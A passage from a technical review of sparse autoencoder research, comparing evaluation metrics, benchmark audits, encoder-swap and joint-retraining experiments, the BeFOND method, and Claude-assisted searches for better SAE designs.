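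- For dictionary MCC, c_ij is the similarity between a true direction and an atom, usually their cosine. No code enters the calculation.
- For code MCC, c_ij is the correlation, over many inputs, between a feature's true coefficient and the learned one. No atom enters the calculation.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues report code MCC under the name MCC and track the cosines of the atoms separately. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, use the same name for dictionary MCC, so MCC values from the two papers cannot be compared. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) uses code MCC in an encoder swap. It keeps each trained dictionary, so dictionary MCC cannot change, and measures code MCC again after computing new codes with 50 iterations of FISTA.

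Dictionary MCC averages the cosine similarity between atoms and the true features they are matched to, so a score of 0.8 could mean that every atom is about 37 degrees off, or that four fifths of the atoms are perfect and the rest are orthogonal to their matched features. When the dictionary has fewer atoms than there are true features, the average covers only the matched features. A score of 1 then means that every atom is right, even though the SAE has missed some features.

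Code MCC ignores scale. An encoder that halves every coefficient gets the same score as one that returns the true values, so the measure doesn't detect proportional shrinkage. It can also be high when the support is wrong. Suppose a feature is active on 10% of inputs with a coefficient of 5, and the encoder returns 5 on those inputs and 0.5 on all others. The correlation is perfect, although the encoder gives the feature a nonzero coefficient on every input.

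Support precision and recall detect this error. Precision is the share of an atom's activations on which its matched feature is present, and recall is the share of the feature's appearances on which the atom is active. In the example, recall is 1 but precision is 0.1, so their harmonic mean, F1, is 0.18. These measures ignore the size of the coefficients, so they don't detect shrinkage unless it reduces a coefficient to zero.

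The dictionary can still affect a score meant for the codes, through the way atoms are matched to features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso pair each atom with the true feature whose direction is closest, and then compare when the two are active. If an atom points to the wrong feature, its F1 can be low even though its coefficient tracks another feature perfectly. A score for the codes alone would have to match atoms to features by their activity.

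### Metrics for real language models

Nobody has a list of the true features of a language model, so SAEBench relies on indirect tests, two of which use only the codes.

Sparse probing checks whether a few coefficients are enough to recognise a known concept, such as a text's language or a person's profession. Karvonen and colleagues encode each text, average the codes over its tokens, and select the k coefficients that differ most between texts with and without the concept. They then train a linear classifier, called a probe, on those k coefficients and measure its accuracy on new texts, without using the decoder at any step.

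Automated interpretation tests whether a language model can describe when a feature is active. The model writes a description from passages that activate the feature, and a judge model uses that description to predict which of 14 other passages activate the feature. The SAEBench version uses only activations, though an evaluator could add evidence from the atom itself, such as the words it makes the model under study more likely to produce.

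Steering with a single atom is at the other end. It changes the activation vector to

x′ = x + αa_j

where α sets the strength. Once the researcher has chosen j and α, no code is involved. Choosing j usually does involve codes, however. For their steering test on refusals, the Qwen3 researchers looked for features that were often and strongly active on the tokens of a refusal. If such a test fails, the atom may be bad, or the codes may have led the researchers to the wrong one.

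Three other tests use both parts in sequence. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a probe that has learned an unwanted shortcut. Karvonen and colleagues train such a probe to tell professors from nurses on data in which all the professors are male and all the nurses female, so it learns gender as well as profession. They then find the features most associated with gender, set their coefficients to zero, and measure how much better the probe recognises professions on balanced data. The score is the share of the possible improvement that zeroing them achieves.

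Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) trains a separate probe for each of several classes, such as professions. It then removes the SAE features most relevant to one class and compares the drop in accuracy of that class's probe with the drop for the others. With a good SAE, the removal should disable that one probe and leave the rest intact.

The arithmetic shows why both parts matter. After the intervention, Karvonen and colleagues add the original reconstruction error back, so zeroing the coefficients in a set S changes the activation vector to

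x′ = x − Σ_{j∈S} z_j a_j

A linear probe with weights p computes p·x, so removing the features in S lowers its output by the sum of z_j(p·a_j) over S. Each term depends on both the coefficient z_j and the direction of the atom a_j. The codes also help to choose S, and the atoms may too, because SAEBench selects features by how much they contribute to a probe's output.

RAVEL tests whether an intervention can change one fact without changing related ones. One goal is to make a model place Paris in Japan while still giving French as the language spoken there. The evaluators train a mask that selects coefficients, copy those coefficients from the code for Tokyo into the code for Paris, and run the model on the decoded result. The final score averages success at changing the intended attribute and success at leaving the others alone. For this metric, Karvonen and colleagues do not add the reconstruction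 error back, so a poor reconstruction can also lower the score.

The other two SAEBench tests also mix the dictionary and the codes. The unlearning test finds features that are active mostly on dangerous biology text and makes their coefficients negative whenever they are active. The absorption test checks for general features that fail to activate because a more specific feature has taken over their role, as when a feature for words starting with S doesn't activate on some of those words. It measures each feature's contribution along a known direction p, which is again z_j(p·a_j).

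| Metric | Use of the code | Use of the dictionary | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | Weights the atoms | Rebuilds x | Both |
| Loss recovered | Weights the atoms | Rebuilds x for the model | Both |
| Sparse probing | Input to the probe | None | Codes |
| Automated interpretation | Shows when a feature is active | None, or extra evidence | Codes |
| Steering with one atom | None once the atom is chosen | Direction of the change | Dictionary |
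| RAVEL | Selects and supplies coefficients | Carries out the change | Both |
| SCR and TPP | Select features and set the size of the change | Direction of the change | Both |
| Unlearning | Selects features and triggers the change | Direction of the change | Both |
| Absorption | Size of each contribution | Direction of each contribution | Both |
| Dictionary MCC | None | Compared with true directions | Dictionary |
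| Code MCC | Compared with true coefficients | None | Codes |
| Support precision and recall | Compared with true supports | None, or used for matching | Codes, apart from matching |

Karvonen and colleagues group their metrics differently, by the abilities users want from an SAE: detecting concepts, being interpretable, reconstructing activations and keeping concepts separate. Their concept-detection group includes sparse probing, which uses only the codes, and absorption, which uses the dictionary and the codes. They also warn against combining the metrics into one number, because any choice of weights would be arbitrary.

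### SynthSAEBench: separate scores for atoms and activations

SynthSAEBench, a large artificial data set, makes the direct comparisons possible. Its standard version has 16,384 known feature directions in a 768-dimensional space. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso draw the directions at random, then adjust them to reduce their overlaps, but a feature's largest overlap with any other still averages about 0.15. Each artificial activation vector is a weighted sum of the active features plus a fixed offset, so the linear representation hypothesis is true by construction.

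The pattern of activity is designed to resemble what is expected in language models. A few features are common and most are rare, with base probabilities from 40% down to 0.05%. Some features tend to occur together. Two thirds of the features (10,880) belong to 128 trees, in which a specific feature can be active only if its more general parent is, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". Features with the same parent cannot be active together. On average, 34 features are active at once.

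The recommended SAE has only 4,096 atoms, on the assumption that real SAEs also have fewer atoms than the model has features. This makes the task harder, since an SAE can lower its error by mixing several features into one atom. The benchmark reports dictionary MCC for the atoms, precision, recall and F1 for the activations, and explained variance. It also reports how many different true features the atoms represent, since several atoms can have the same closest feature.

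The separate scores, MCC and F1, ranked the SAEs differently from explained variance. Matryoshka SAEs, whose training requires the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct the data without the rest, had the best MCC and F1 despite poor explained variance. Matching-pursuit SAEs had the best explained variance but did poorly on the other two.

MCC and F1 can also move in opposite directions, which a single score for "feature recovery" would hide. When the authors made the strength of active features more variable, MCC rose and F1 fell for every type of SAE. The authors suggest that strong activations make a feature's direction easier to learn, while weak activations are hard to tell from the interference of other features.

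No SAE got an F1 above about 0.88. Probes trained on the same activation vectors with the correct labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the vectors contained most of the necessary information. Because these data satisfy the assumptions behind SAEs, failures here suggest that SAEs may also fail on real models. Success would be weaker evidence, since real features may not be linear and nobody knows how realistic the chosen correlations and trees are.

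### Chanin's audit of SAEBench

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, checked the SAEBench metrics in several ways. One check, much like the first experiment at the start of this section, used a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 atoms, trained on the language model Gemma-2-2B. Chanin shuffled the SAE's decoder so that each coefficient multiplied a different feature's atom, which left the codes unchanged.

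| Metric | Original SAE | Shuffled atoms |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, k = 5 | 0.858 | 0.857 |
| sae-probes, k = 5 | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.790 | 0.790 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 |
| SCR, 10 features | 0.208 | −0.002 |
| TPP, 10 features | 0.046 | 0.004 |

Sae-probes is a newer form of sparse probing that uses 113 data sets instead of five. The top three scores barely changed, which confirms that these metrics do not depend on the dictionary. The RAVEL and SCR scores fell sharply. Two of Chanin's appendices list RAVEL as an encoder-only metric, but its drop shows that it is not. The evidence on TPP is weaker than Chanin's summary suggests, because the original score of 0.046 varied by 0.029 between repeated runs.

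Shuffling the atoms keeps the same set of atoms and changes only which coefficients each one is paired with. Dictionary MCC would not change, because it ignores the order of the atoms, but explained variance would fall sharply. The control therefore shows whether a metric depends on that pairing, but it does not make the dictionary's directions worse.

To test whether the metrics track real quality, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench, using five designs at seven levels of sparsity. He built artificial versions of sparse probing, SCR and TPP, replacing questions about professions with questions such as "is feature 1,347 active?" Automated interpretation and RAVEL need real language, so he could not test them this way. He also built an oracle whose atoms are the 4,096 most common true directions and whose encoder returns their true coefficients.

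The table gives Spearman correlations across the 35 trained SAEs. A value of 1 means that two measures rank the SAEs in the same order, and −1 means that they rank them in opposite orders.

| Test | Correlation with dictionary MCC | Correlation with F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing for one feature, k = 1 | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| Sparse probing for one feature, k = 4 | 0.76 | 0.46 |
| Sparse probing for one feature, k = 16 | 0.49 | −0.22 |
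| Sparse probing for combinations, k = 16 | 0.87 | 0.51 |
| SCR, 10 features | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| SCR, 500 features | −0.64 | −0.42 |
| TPP, 10 features | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP, 500 features | 0.60 | −0.49 |

At SCR's standard setting of 10 features, the perfect oracle scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. With 500 features, better SAEs tended to score worse. One possible reason is that a good SAE represents the unwanted concept with only one or two atoms, so removing many more destroys information the probe uses. At the standard setting, SCR's correlation with dictionary MCC also varied from 0.90 to −0.10 across versions of the synthetic data, although each of the additional versions had only five trained SAEs.

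TPP at its standard setting had almost no relation to dictionary MCC. On real activations from Gemma-2-2B, both SCR and TPP with 500 features fell during training, as if training made the SAEs worse. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both metrics.

The audit also measured noise by evaluating one SAE five times with different random seeds. The standard deviation was about 0.2% of the mean for sae-probes and the main RAVEL score, but 39% for TPP with 10 features. With one run per SAE, a difference has to exceed 0.035 in sparse probing at k = 1, or 0.086 in SCR with 500 features, to be reliable, and many design changes have smaller effects.

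Even a metric with little noise may fail to distinguish similar SAEs. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE that differed in one setting, using three random seeds for each. He calculated how much of the variation in each metric came from the setting, as opposed to the seed or the point in training. The setting accounted for more than a fifth of the variation in only seven of 34 metrics: four basic measures, including reconstruction error, explained variance and the share of atoms in use, two versions of sae-probes, and the main RAVEL score. Apart from sae-probes and the share of atoms in use, these metrics all depend on both the dictionary and the codes, so a better score often doesn't make clear which of the two improved.

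### Why does a score for codes track the dictionary?

Sparse probing does not use the atoms, yet it followed dictionary MCC more closely than it followed F1. Chanin attributes this to F1 penalising a feature for being active too often, whereas a probe can use its own threshold. For the example encoder that returned 5 when the feature was present and 0.5 when it was absent, F1 was 0.18, but a probe with a threshold of 2 would make no mistakes. Such false activations become more common as an SAE uses more atoms per input. F1 then falls for most designs, while dictionary MCC stays level or rises slightly.

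But F1 is only one way to score a code. Code MCC would be perfect in the same example, as the probe is. Chanin did not include code MCC, so sparse probing might track it even better than dictionary MCC. His result shows that sparse probing is a poor measure of whether the support is right, which matters for a monitor that raises an alarm for any non-zero coefficient.

Training also links the two parts. For the squared reconstruction error, each training step moves atom a_j in proportion to

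z_j(x − x̂)

so the inputs on which feature j is active determine the atom's direction. An encoder that activates feature j on the right inputs will tend to give it a good atom. Across SAEs that researchers have trained in the usual way, good codes and good atoms should therefore often occur together, and a test of one can serve as indirect evidence about the other.

Sparse probing gives only indirect evidence about the dictionary, and that evidence is limited even for ordinary SAEs. At k = 16, nearly all the trained SAEs identified single features with more than 99% accuracy, although their dictionary MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. In a version of the synthetic data where features were active half as often, the correlation between probing accuracy and MCC at k = 16 was zero across the five trained SAEs. Sparse probing also stops tracking dictionary quality when the dictionary or encoder is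 changed separately after training. Shuffling the atoms left probing accuracy unchanged, and replacing the encoder could raise or lower it even though the atoms stayed the same.

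## Does replacing the encoder improve results when the dictionary stays the same?

Researchers have tried stronger inference procedures in two kinds of experiment. An encoder swap keeps a trained dictionary fixed and computes new codes with the new procedure, so any change in the results comes from the procedure. In joint retraining, the new procedure is part of training, so the dictionary changes too.

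Let Q(D, I) be the score that dictionary D gets with inference procedure I, on whatever metric the researchers choose. If an ordinary SAE has dictionary D₁ and encoder I₁, and a retrained system has D₂ and I₂, the difference between their scores has two parts:

Q(D₂, I₂) − Q(D₁, I₁) = [Q(D₁, I₂) − Q(D₁, I₁)] + [Q(D₂, I₂) − Q(D₁, I₂)]

The left-hand bracket is the effect of swapping the encoder, and the right-hand bracket is the effect of changing the dictionary. Retraining both together measures only the sum of these effects. A gain could therefore come entirely from better atoms, even if the new procedure makes the codes worse.

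Replacing the encoder while keeping the dictionary fixed has clearly improved reconstruction. The evidence that it helps recover the right features is weaker, and the most striking gains in feature recovery come from retraining the encoder and dictionary together.

### Better reconstruction from the same atoms

In a 2024 experiment at Google DeepMind, Lewis Smith took SAEs trained with different L1 penalties on the neurons of a one-layer language model, discarded their encoders, and computed new codes with gradient pursuit. Because this solver lets the user choose the number of atoms, Smith could test every dictionary at many values of L0 and measure the loss recovered at each.

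At equal L0, gradient pursuit generally recovered significantly more of the loss than the SAEs' own encoders. The results were similar at other points in the network and on larger models. With a random dictionary of the same size, gradient pursuit did very poorly, so it could not make up for bad atoms.

Smith also used gradient pursuit to compare the dictionaries with each other. The best one came from an SAE whose encoder used 99 atoms per input on average. It stayed ahead even when gradient pursuit used far fewer atoms. At 20 atoms per input, it did better than a dictionary trained to use 20. This may be because a weaker L1 penalty lets each atom be active on more inputs during training, which gives it more data to learn from, but the experiment did not test this.

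The ranking did not depend on gradient pursuit. Smith got a similar result by keeping the original encoders and setting all but the k largest coefficients to zero. Smith suggested training SAEs with more active atoms than seems best for interpretability, then reducing the number afterwards.

Shrinkage from the L1 penalty could explain some of gradient pursuit's advantage, so the DeepMind team ran two controls. In one, they rescaled the encoder's coefficients to correct for shrinkage. In the other, they kept the k atoms the encoder selected and optimised only their coefficients. Gradient pursuit consistently beat both, which means its advantage came partly from selecting different atoms.

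The comparison at equal L0 still favours the solver somewhat, because an SAE's encoder often gives many atoms tiny coefficients that count towards L0 but barely affect the reconstruction. If an encoder activates 40 atoms and 10 of them contribute almost nothing, a solver that also uses 40 has 10 additional useful atoms. The control that let the encoder choose its k strongest atoms partly addresses this concern, because it drops the tiny coefficients before the comparison.

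The two procedures also differed on weak activations. Smith plotted the coefficients they gave to one interpretable feature, using an SAE with an L0 of about 40 and gradient pursuit with the same target L0. The two sets of coefficients were highly correlated when the feature was strongly active, but barely correlated when it was weakly active. When gradient pursuit used the feature at all, it usually gave it a large coefficient.

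If other features behave like this one, a monitor that responds only to high activations would work about equally well with either procedure, but one that responds to any non-zero coefficient would not. Smith did not know whether the weak activations were noise or real signals that the two procedures detect differently. Answering that would require knowing which features are present.

### Do better solvers find the true codes?

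O'Neill and colleagues tested this on synthetic data. Each activation vector had 8 entries and combined 3 of 16 known features. They ran experiments with the true codes known, with the true dictionary known, and with neither known. They compared a standard SAE encoder with a multilayer perceptron (MLP) and with solvers that minimise the error plus an L1 penalty for each input. Like the SAE encoder, the MLP computes the code in one pass, but it has an extra hidden layer.

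| Setting and method | Type of experiment | Code MCC | Dictionary MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| True codes known: MLP | Encoder alone | About 0.1 above the SAE | No dictionary |
| True dictionary known: MLP | Encoder swap | Nearly 10% above the SAE | Perfect by design |
| True dictionary known: solver | Encoder swap | Highest of the three | Perfect by design |
| Neither known: solver on the SAE's dictionary | Encoder swap | Similar to the SAE | Same as the SAE |
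| Neither known: MLP | Joint retraining | Slightly above the SAE | About 10% above the SAE |
| Neither known: sparse coding | Joint retraining | More than 10% above the SAE | About 10% above the SAE |

O'Neill and colleagues trained each encoder to predict the known true codes directly, without a dictionary. This test shows what an encoder can compute when it is trained on the right answers. The widest MLP reached a code MCC of about 0.6, and the SAE encoder about 0.1 less. The gap was slightly larger when they repeated the test with 1,000 features, 200 dimensions, 20 active features and 500,000 training examples. The MLPs need more computation per step, but at each scale, MLPs of every width overtook the SAE after roughly the same total computation.

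The researchers held the true dictionary fixed and changed only the inference procedure. The per-input solver, which started from the SAE's codes, had the highest code MCC, about 0.75. When the researchers made some features much more common and stronger than others, the best score rose to about 0.85.

A better solver could probably have done much better. There are only 560 ways to choose 3 atoms from 16, and unless the atoms are arranged in some special way, only one three-atom code rebuilds each vector exactly. A program that tried all 560 combinations would therefore find the true code every time. The experiment shows that the SAE encoder does worse than the solver it was tested against, but the full amortisation gap is larger than the difference between those two.

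The solver may also have had advantages unrelated to amortisation. By the paper's stated objectives, the encoders in this setting minimise only reconstruction error, while the solver also minimises an L1 penalty, which favours sparse codes like the true ones. The true coefficients come from a bell curve centred on zero, so about half of the active ones are negative, and a ReLU encoder cannot output negative values. Even if such an encoder got every positive coefficient right and returned zero for the rest, its code MCC would be only about 0.73.

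When neither the codes nor the dictionary was known, the solver's advantage almost disappeared. It had to use the dictionary the SAE had learned, and its code MCC was about the same as the SAE encoder's. Sparse coding, which also optimises the codes for each input during training, scored more than 10% higher. By the formula, replacing the encoder contributed almost nothing to this gain, nearly all of which came with the new dictionary.

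That conclusion depends on the two solvers being about equally good. O'Neill and colleagues say that their solver for the SAE's dictionary was basic and that matching pursuit might have done better. Their test was also small, with about 1,000 training vectors and five runs. But a swap by Barin-Pacela and colleagues also did not close the gap in feature recovery.

The MLP showed a different pattern. Retraining with it improved the dictionary by about 10% but barely improved the codes.

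The direction of the L0 caveat also depends on the solver. Gradient pursuit gives small coefficients to few atoms, but O'Neill and colleagues' sparse coding gave every atom at least a tiny coefficient, so its L0 depended on the cutoff for counting an atom as active. For most cutoffs, sparse coding had a higher code MCC than the SAE at the same L0.

### Swaps that repair defects in SAEs

On real language models, researchers can't compare codes with the true ones, but they can look for defects. Some atoms are never active (dead atoms), and others are active on most inputs. A concept may be split across several atoms, or a specific feature may absorb part of a general feature's role. In *The Price of Amortized Inference in Sparse Autoencoders*, Sun, Wang and Hu (2026) argue that all these defects come from using one encoder for every input.

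Two of their interventions replace the encoder but keep the decoder. Semi-amortised inference starts from the encoder's code and refines it with a few steps of ISTA for each input. Non-amortised inference solves for the code from scratch. The researchers adjusted the L1 penalty to keep the number of active atoms comparable.

A third method, LocA-SAE, sorts the atoms into eight groups by how varied the inputs that activate them are. It gives each group its own encoder and its own limit on active atoms, then trains the system further.

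A summary of *The Price of Amortized inference in Sparse Autoencoders* gives the following results for the language models Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. The splitting score is how much a probe's F1 improves when the probe can use two features instead of one. Lower is better in every column.

| Model and method | Type | Normalised error | Dead atoms | Splitting | Absorption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
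| Pythia, TopK encoder | Baseline | 1.499 | 0.307 | 0.053 | 0.225 |
| Pythia, semi-amortised | Encoder swap | 0.087 | 0.022 | 0.036 | 0.134 |
| Pythia, LocA-SAE | Joint retraining | 0.427 | 0.000 | 0.013 | 0.055 |
| Gemma, JumpReLU encoder | Baseline | 0.341 | 0.102 | 0.032 | 0.923 |
| Gemma, semi-amortised | Encoder swap | 0.236 | 0.086 | 0.001 | 0.000 |

Replacing the encoder improved every measure on both models. But the Pythia baseline was broken. Its normalised error of 1.499 was worse than ignoring the input and returning a constant. Refinement would improve almost any code that bad, so the drop to 0.087 is weak evidence of how much a well-trained encoder loses through amortisation. The Gemma baseline was more reasonable, and its error fell by about a third.

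The fall in dead atoms is also hard to interpret. A dead atom has a coefficient of zero on every input, so the reconstruction error gives it no training signal, and its direction may not have changed since it died. A solver can use that direction to reduce the error whether or not it corresponds to a feature. Fewer dead atoms after a swap therefore show that the solver uses more of the dictionary, but not that it recovers more concepts.

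On Gemma, absorption fell from 0.923 to exactly zero. If this means that general features now activate wherever they should, it is the best evidence that replacing the encoder can improve the codes of a language model's SAE. But the measure counts cases in which the general feature is inactive and related features are active. A solver could lower it by giving the general feature a tiny coefficient in those cases, even if a more specific feature still represented most of the concept. Checking the size of the coefficients would show whether this happened.

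Better reconstruction did not always reduce defects. For a BatchTopK SAE, increasing ISTA from 5 to 50 steps cut the normalised error from 0.477 to 0.046, but absorption, one of the defects, rose slightly from 0.110 to 0.121.

LocA-SAE also weakens the case that per-input optimisation is the main source of better results. It computes its codes in one pass. Its error on Pythia was almost five times that of the semi-amortised method, but it had fewer dead atoms, less splitting and less absorption. Because it combines new encoders, separate limits for each group and extra training, its results do not show which change helped. The limits alone could reduce dead atoms, because they reserve places in the code for every group.

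### BeFOND: iterative inference and a new learning rule

Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, replaced both halves of the SAE. Their method, BeFOND, has no encoder. It treats each feature as either on or off, and repeatedly updates the probability r_i that feature i is on. Let u_i be the log-odds of that probability. For atoms of length one and noise of unit variance, the update moves u_i at the rate

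a_i·x − Σ_{j≠i} (a_i·a_j) r_j − ½ − β(u_i − u_i⁰)

The inner product a_i·x is the raw evidence for feature i. The sum subtracts the part of this evidence that other features already explain, in proportion to their probability. The ½ is a fixed penalty from the atom's squared length, and the last term pulls u_i towards its usual value, u_i⁰.

In the earlier example with features 1 and 3 both active at strength 1, TopK and the greedy solvers wrongly chose a2, which had the largest inner product (1.4). In BeFOND, if features 1 and 3 are probably on, they explain 0.6 and 0.8 of that 1.4, which leaves no evidence for feature 2, and the fixed penalty pushes its probability down. The result can depend on the starting point, though. If BeFOND starts with a probability near 1 for feature 2, the evidence for feature 1 falls from 1 to 0.4 and the evidence for feature 3 from 1 to 0.2, both below the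 fixed penalty of ½.

Vafaii and colleagues prove that a one-pass encoder cannot reproduce this reasoning exactly. When the data contain noise and two atoms are neither parallel nor perpendicular, no single weighted sum of the input is enough to compute the probability that either feature is on. The proof covers ReLU and JumpReLU encoders but not TopK, which compares atoms with each other. The encoder for a1 and a2 in the earlier example recovered the coefficients exactly only because there was no noise.

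The other half of the method is a new rule for learning the dictionary. In ordinary gradient training, a feature that is active on 1% of inputs gets on average a hundredth of the update that an always-active feature gets for the same error. BeFOND's rule compensates for this difference. Base probabilities in SynthSAEBench range from 40% down to 0.05%, so plain gradient descent would take at least 800 times as long to correct the rarest feature as the most common one. Vafaii and colleagues prove that their rule removes the difference if the codes stay fixed and the average activity matches the model's prediction. Adam, the optimiser used to train many SAEs, already makes part of this correction.

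On SynthSAEBench, when each method had one atom per true feature, BeFOND had higher dictionary MCC, overall F1, and F1 on the rarest quarter of features than every SAE in the comparison. In another test, the researchers packed the features into fewer dimensions to increase their overlap, and BeFOND's dictionary MCC fell only modestly.

They also trained it on Gemma-2-2B, with up to 524,000 atoms. At the largest size, it had the best scores for sparse probing with one feature and for RAVEL, the test of changing one fact while leaving others alone:

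| Method | Inference | Training tokens | Probing accuracy | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeFOND | Iterative | 50 million | 0.789 | 0.827 |
| One-pass SAEs | Encoder | 50 million | 0.774 (Matryoshka) | 0.748 (BatchTopK) |
| Gemma Scope SAE | Encoder | 8 billion | 0.774 | 0.756 |
| Mean-field baseline | Iterative | 50 million | 0.751 | 0.685 |

BeFOND's probing accuracy is only 1.5 percentage points higher than that of the best one-pass SAE, but the difference is well above the typical noise in this version of the test, and each score is an average over several training runs. The differences in accuracy were smaller when the probes used five features instead of one. Increasing the dictionary from 16,000 to 524,000 atoms raised BeFOND's probing accuracy by 1.8 points, compared with about 0.6 for the BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs.

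BeFOND matched the Gemma Scope SAE's probing accuracy after about 6 million tokens, less than a thousandth of the 8 billion used to train that SAE. The reduction in computation is proportionally smaller, because BeFOND performs several inference steps for each token and its dictionary updates take more computation. The two systems also used different preprocessing.

All of these results come from joint retraining. BeFOND differs from the one-pass SAEs in its inference procedure, its learning rule and its on-off features, so we can't tell from the comparison which of these produced the gains. The mean-field baseline also computes its codes iteratively but learns its dictionary with Adam. It did worse than the one-pass SAEs on both tests, so iterative inference during training is not enough by itself to produce the gains. The learning rule is an obvious candidate for what else is needed, although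 the baseline's inference steps also differ from BeFOND's.

An ablation gives more direct evidence that inference matters. When Vafaii and colleagues removed the term that lets features compete, dictionary recovery got worse as the overlap between features increased. Restoring only the part that lets features suppress each other reversed much of the loss. But in each case the dictionary was learned from the altered codes, so the ablation measures the effect of inference on learning. It doesn't show how much competition would improve the codes for a finished dictionary.

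### Claude's search for a better SAE

In March 2026, Chanin had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 try to improve SAEs on SynthSAEBench with little supervision. In each sprint, Claude chose an idea, wrote the code, trained an SAE for about 20 minutes and reported the result. The best earlier design, a Matryoshka SAE with 4,096 atoms, had an F1 of 0.88 and a dictionary MCC of 0.78. Claude raised F1 to 0.95 overnight. Within another day, with occasional suggestions from Chanin, F1 reached 0.97, which matches that of probes trained on the correct labels. Dictionary MCC rose to 0.84.

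The final system combined five changes:

- a LISTA-style encoder, which refines its first code once;
- a limit on active atoms that starts high and falls during training;
- a change to how the nested parts of the Matryoshka dictionary influence each other's training;
- sorting atoms by how often they are active, so that the common ones come first in the nesting;
- a loss that gives slightly more weight to badly reconstructed inputs.

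Only the LISTA-style encoder changes how the finished SAE computes a code. After the usual first pass, it applies the same encoder weights to the residual and adds 0.3 times the result. Claude found the idea in Gregor and LeCun's 2010 paper without prompting, and the change improved performance by a few percentage points. The falling limit also changes how the SAE computes codes, but only during training. The other three changes alter what the dictionary learns.

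Using more than three refinement iterations, or learning separate weights for each one, raised explained variance but made the codes follow the true features less closely. This matches the pattern in Sun and colleagues' longer ISTA runs, where reconstruction improved but feature recovery got worse, except that here the dictionary was changing too. Chanin suspects that extra steps let the SAE exploit correlations between features.

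Training the LISTA-style encoder also adjusts the dictionary through the refinement step, so even its gain of a few percentage points does not come purely from better inference. When Chanin trained only the decoder, using the true coefficients of 4,096 features as the codes, the dictionary reached an MCC of about 0.87. Perfect inference would therefore not have raised the MCC to 1, at least with this loss and so few atoms. Claude's 0.84 was already close to that limit.

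Another researcher, also using Claude agents, reported an F1 of 0.989 with a method that works after training. For each active atom, it computes

s_j = a_j·(x − x̂) + z_j‖a_j‖²

The quantity s_j is atom j's inner product with what would be left of x if the code did not include that atom. If s_j is below a threshold, the method removes the atom from the code. This step is an encoder swap because it leaves the dictionary unchanged. It targets the false activations that lower F1, but we can't tell how much it helped because the researcher's message gave only the final score, not the F1 of the same SAE without the step.

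Both searches optimised scores on a single synthetic data set, and Chanin thinks some of Claude's gains are specific to that data set. Early results on language models were mixed. At a weight of 0.3, the refinement step seemed to break the SAEs, and at smaller weights Chanin could not distinguish any effect from noise. A proper test of one design change on SAEBench can cost more than $1,000 in compute.

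### What a swap can and cannot settle

If a solver lowers the reconstruction error with the same atoms at the same L0, the encoder was not making the best use of its dictionary. This is true even if none of the atoms corresponds to a real feature. Swaps give such clear results on reconstruction because the solver minimises the same error that the metric measures, separately for each input.

For the same reason, the improvement is weak evidence about features. In O'Neill and colleagues' work, the solver improved the codes when the dictionary was correct but hardly helped with their learned one. We can't tell from Smith's swap which of these dictionaries a language model's SAE is more like. Smith inspected a few features by hand and found no obvious difference in how interpretable the two sets of activations were.

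The joint experiments could be much more informative with little extra work, because the trained dictionaries already exist. Running Claude's final SAE with and without its refinement step would measure that step's direct effect. For BeFOND, a useful experiment would freeze its dictionary, train a one-pass encoder for it, and repeat the probing and RAVEL tests. If most of the advantage remained, users could have the better dictionary without running iterative inference on every token.

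## Do stronger inference procedures find features that the network uses?

A solver can accurately reconstruct an activation vector using features that play no part in the network's computation. Anthropic raised this concern in *Towards Monosemanticity*, and it remains the main argument for keeping an SAE's encoder simple. The team first tried several classic dictionary-learning methods. They chose an SAE because it could scale to the 8 billion activation vectors they wanted to train on, and because iterative methods might be "too strong" and recover features that the network cannot access.

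### The argument for a simple encoder

The argument has four premises:

1. The aim is to find the features that the network uses.
2. A network reads its activations with simple operations. Exact sparse recovery is NP-hard, so the network cannot be doing it.
3. An iterative solver can recover features that simple operations would miss.
4. An SAE's encoder is about as powerful as one of the network's own layers, because both multiply their input by a matrix and then apply a simple non-linear rule.

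If all four hold, a solver may return features that no later layer can read, whereas an SAE's encoder should stay close to what the network can read.

Finding features that the network uses is the right aim for anyone who wants to explain how the network reaches its output. This aim matters less for a monitor that checks whether a text is about dangerous biology, because the monitor can use any information in the activations, including information that the network doesn't use.

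Matching pursuit and FISTA approximate the solution in a moderate number of simple steps, so whether a network could do the same depends on how many such steps it can perform. NP-hardness doesn't settle this, because it only rules out solving the problem exactly and efficiently for every dictionary, which neither procedure does.

An encoder's similarity to a network layer doesn't guarantee that the network uses the features the encoder finds. A simple linear classifier can often detect a property of the input that the network never uses, and so can an SAE's encoder. At most, the similarity is a reason to trust solvers less than encoders.

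### How much can later layers read?

A neuron in the next layer starts by computing a weighted sum of the activations, so a typical layer can use a feature stored as a direction in one step. *Toy Models of Superposition* calls such features "linearly accessible."

Reading each feature with a linear probe limits how many features a network can have active at once. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) finds that when k features are active, the number of dimensions needed grows roughly with k² if linear probes must read them, but only in proportion to k if any decoding method is allowed. Giving the probe an offset and a non-linear rule does not significantly increase the number of features a network can store. Each row of an SAE's encoder and each neuron in a feed-forward layer is a probe of this kind, so the result supports the claim that SAE encoders and feed-forward layers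 are about equally powerful.

It also suggests that the amortisation gap may be small for the features the network uses, even though O'Neill and colleagues proved that it cannot be zero. If later layers have to read a feature in one step, training should favour storing it in a way that makes this possible. According to *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, reading in one step mainly requires each feature's direction to be nearly perpendicular to the probes for other features. The directions can overlap, as a1 and a2 did in the two-atom example, where a linear encoder was exact. Barin-Pacela and colleagues, however, argue that the gap is largest when features are correlated or hierarchical, and that real networks have such features.

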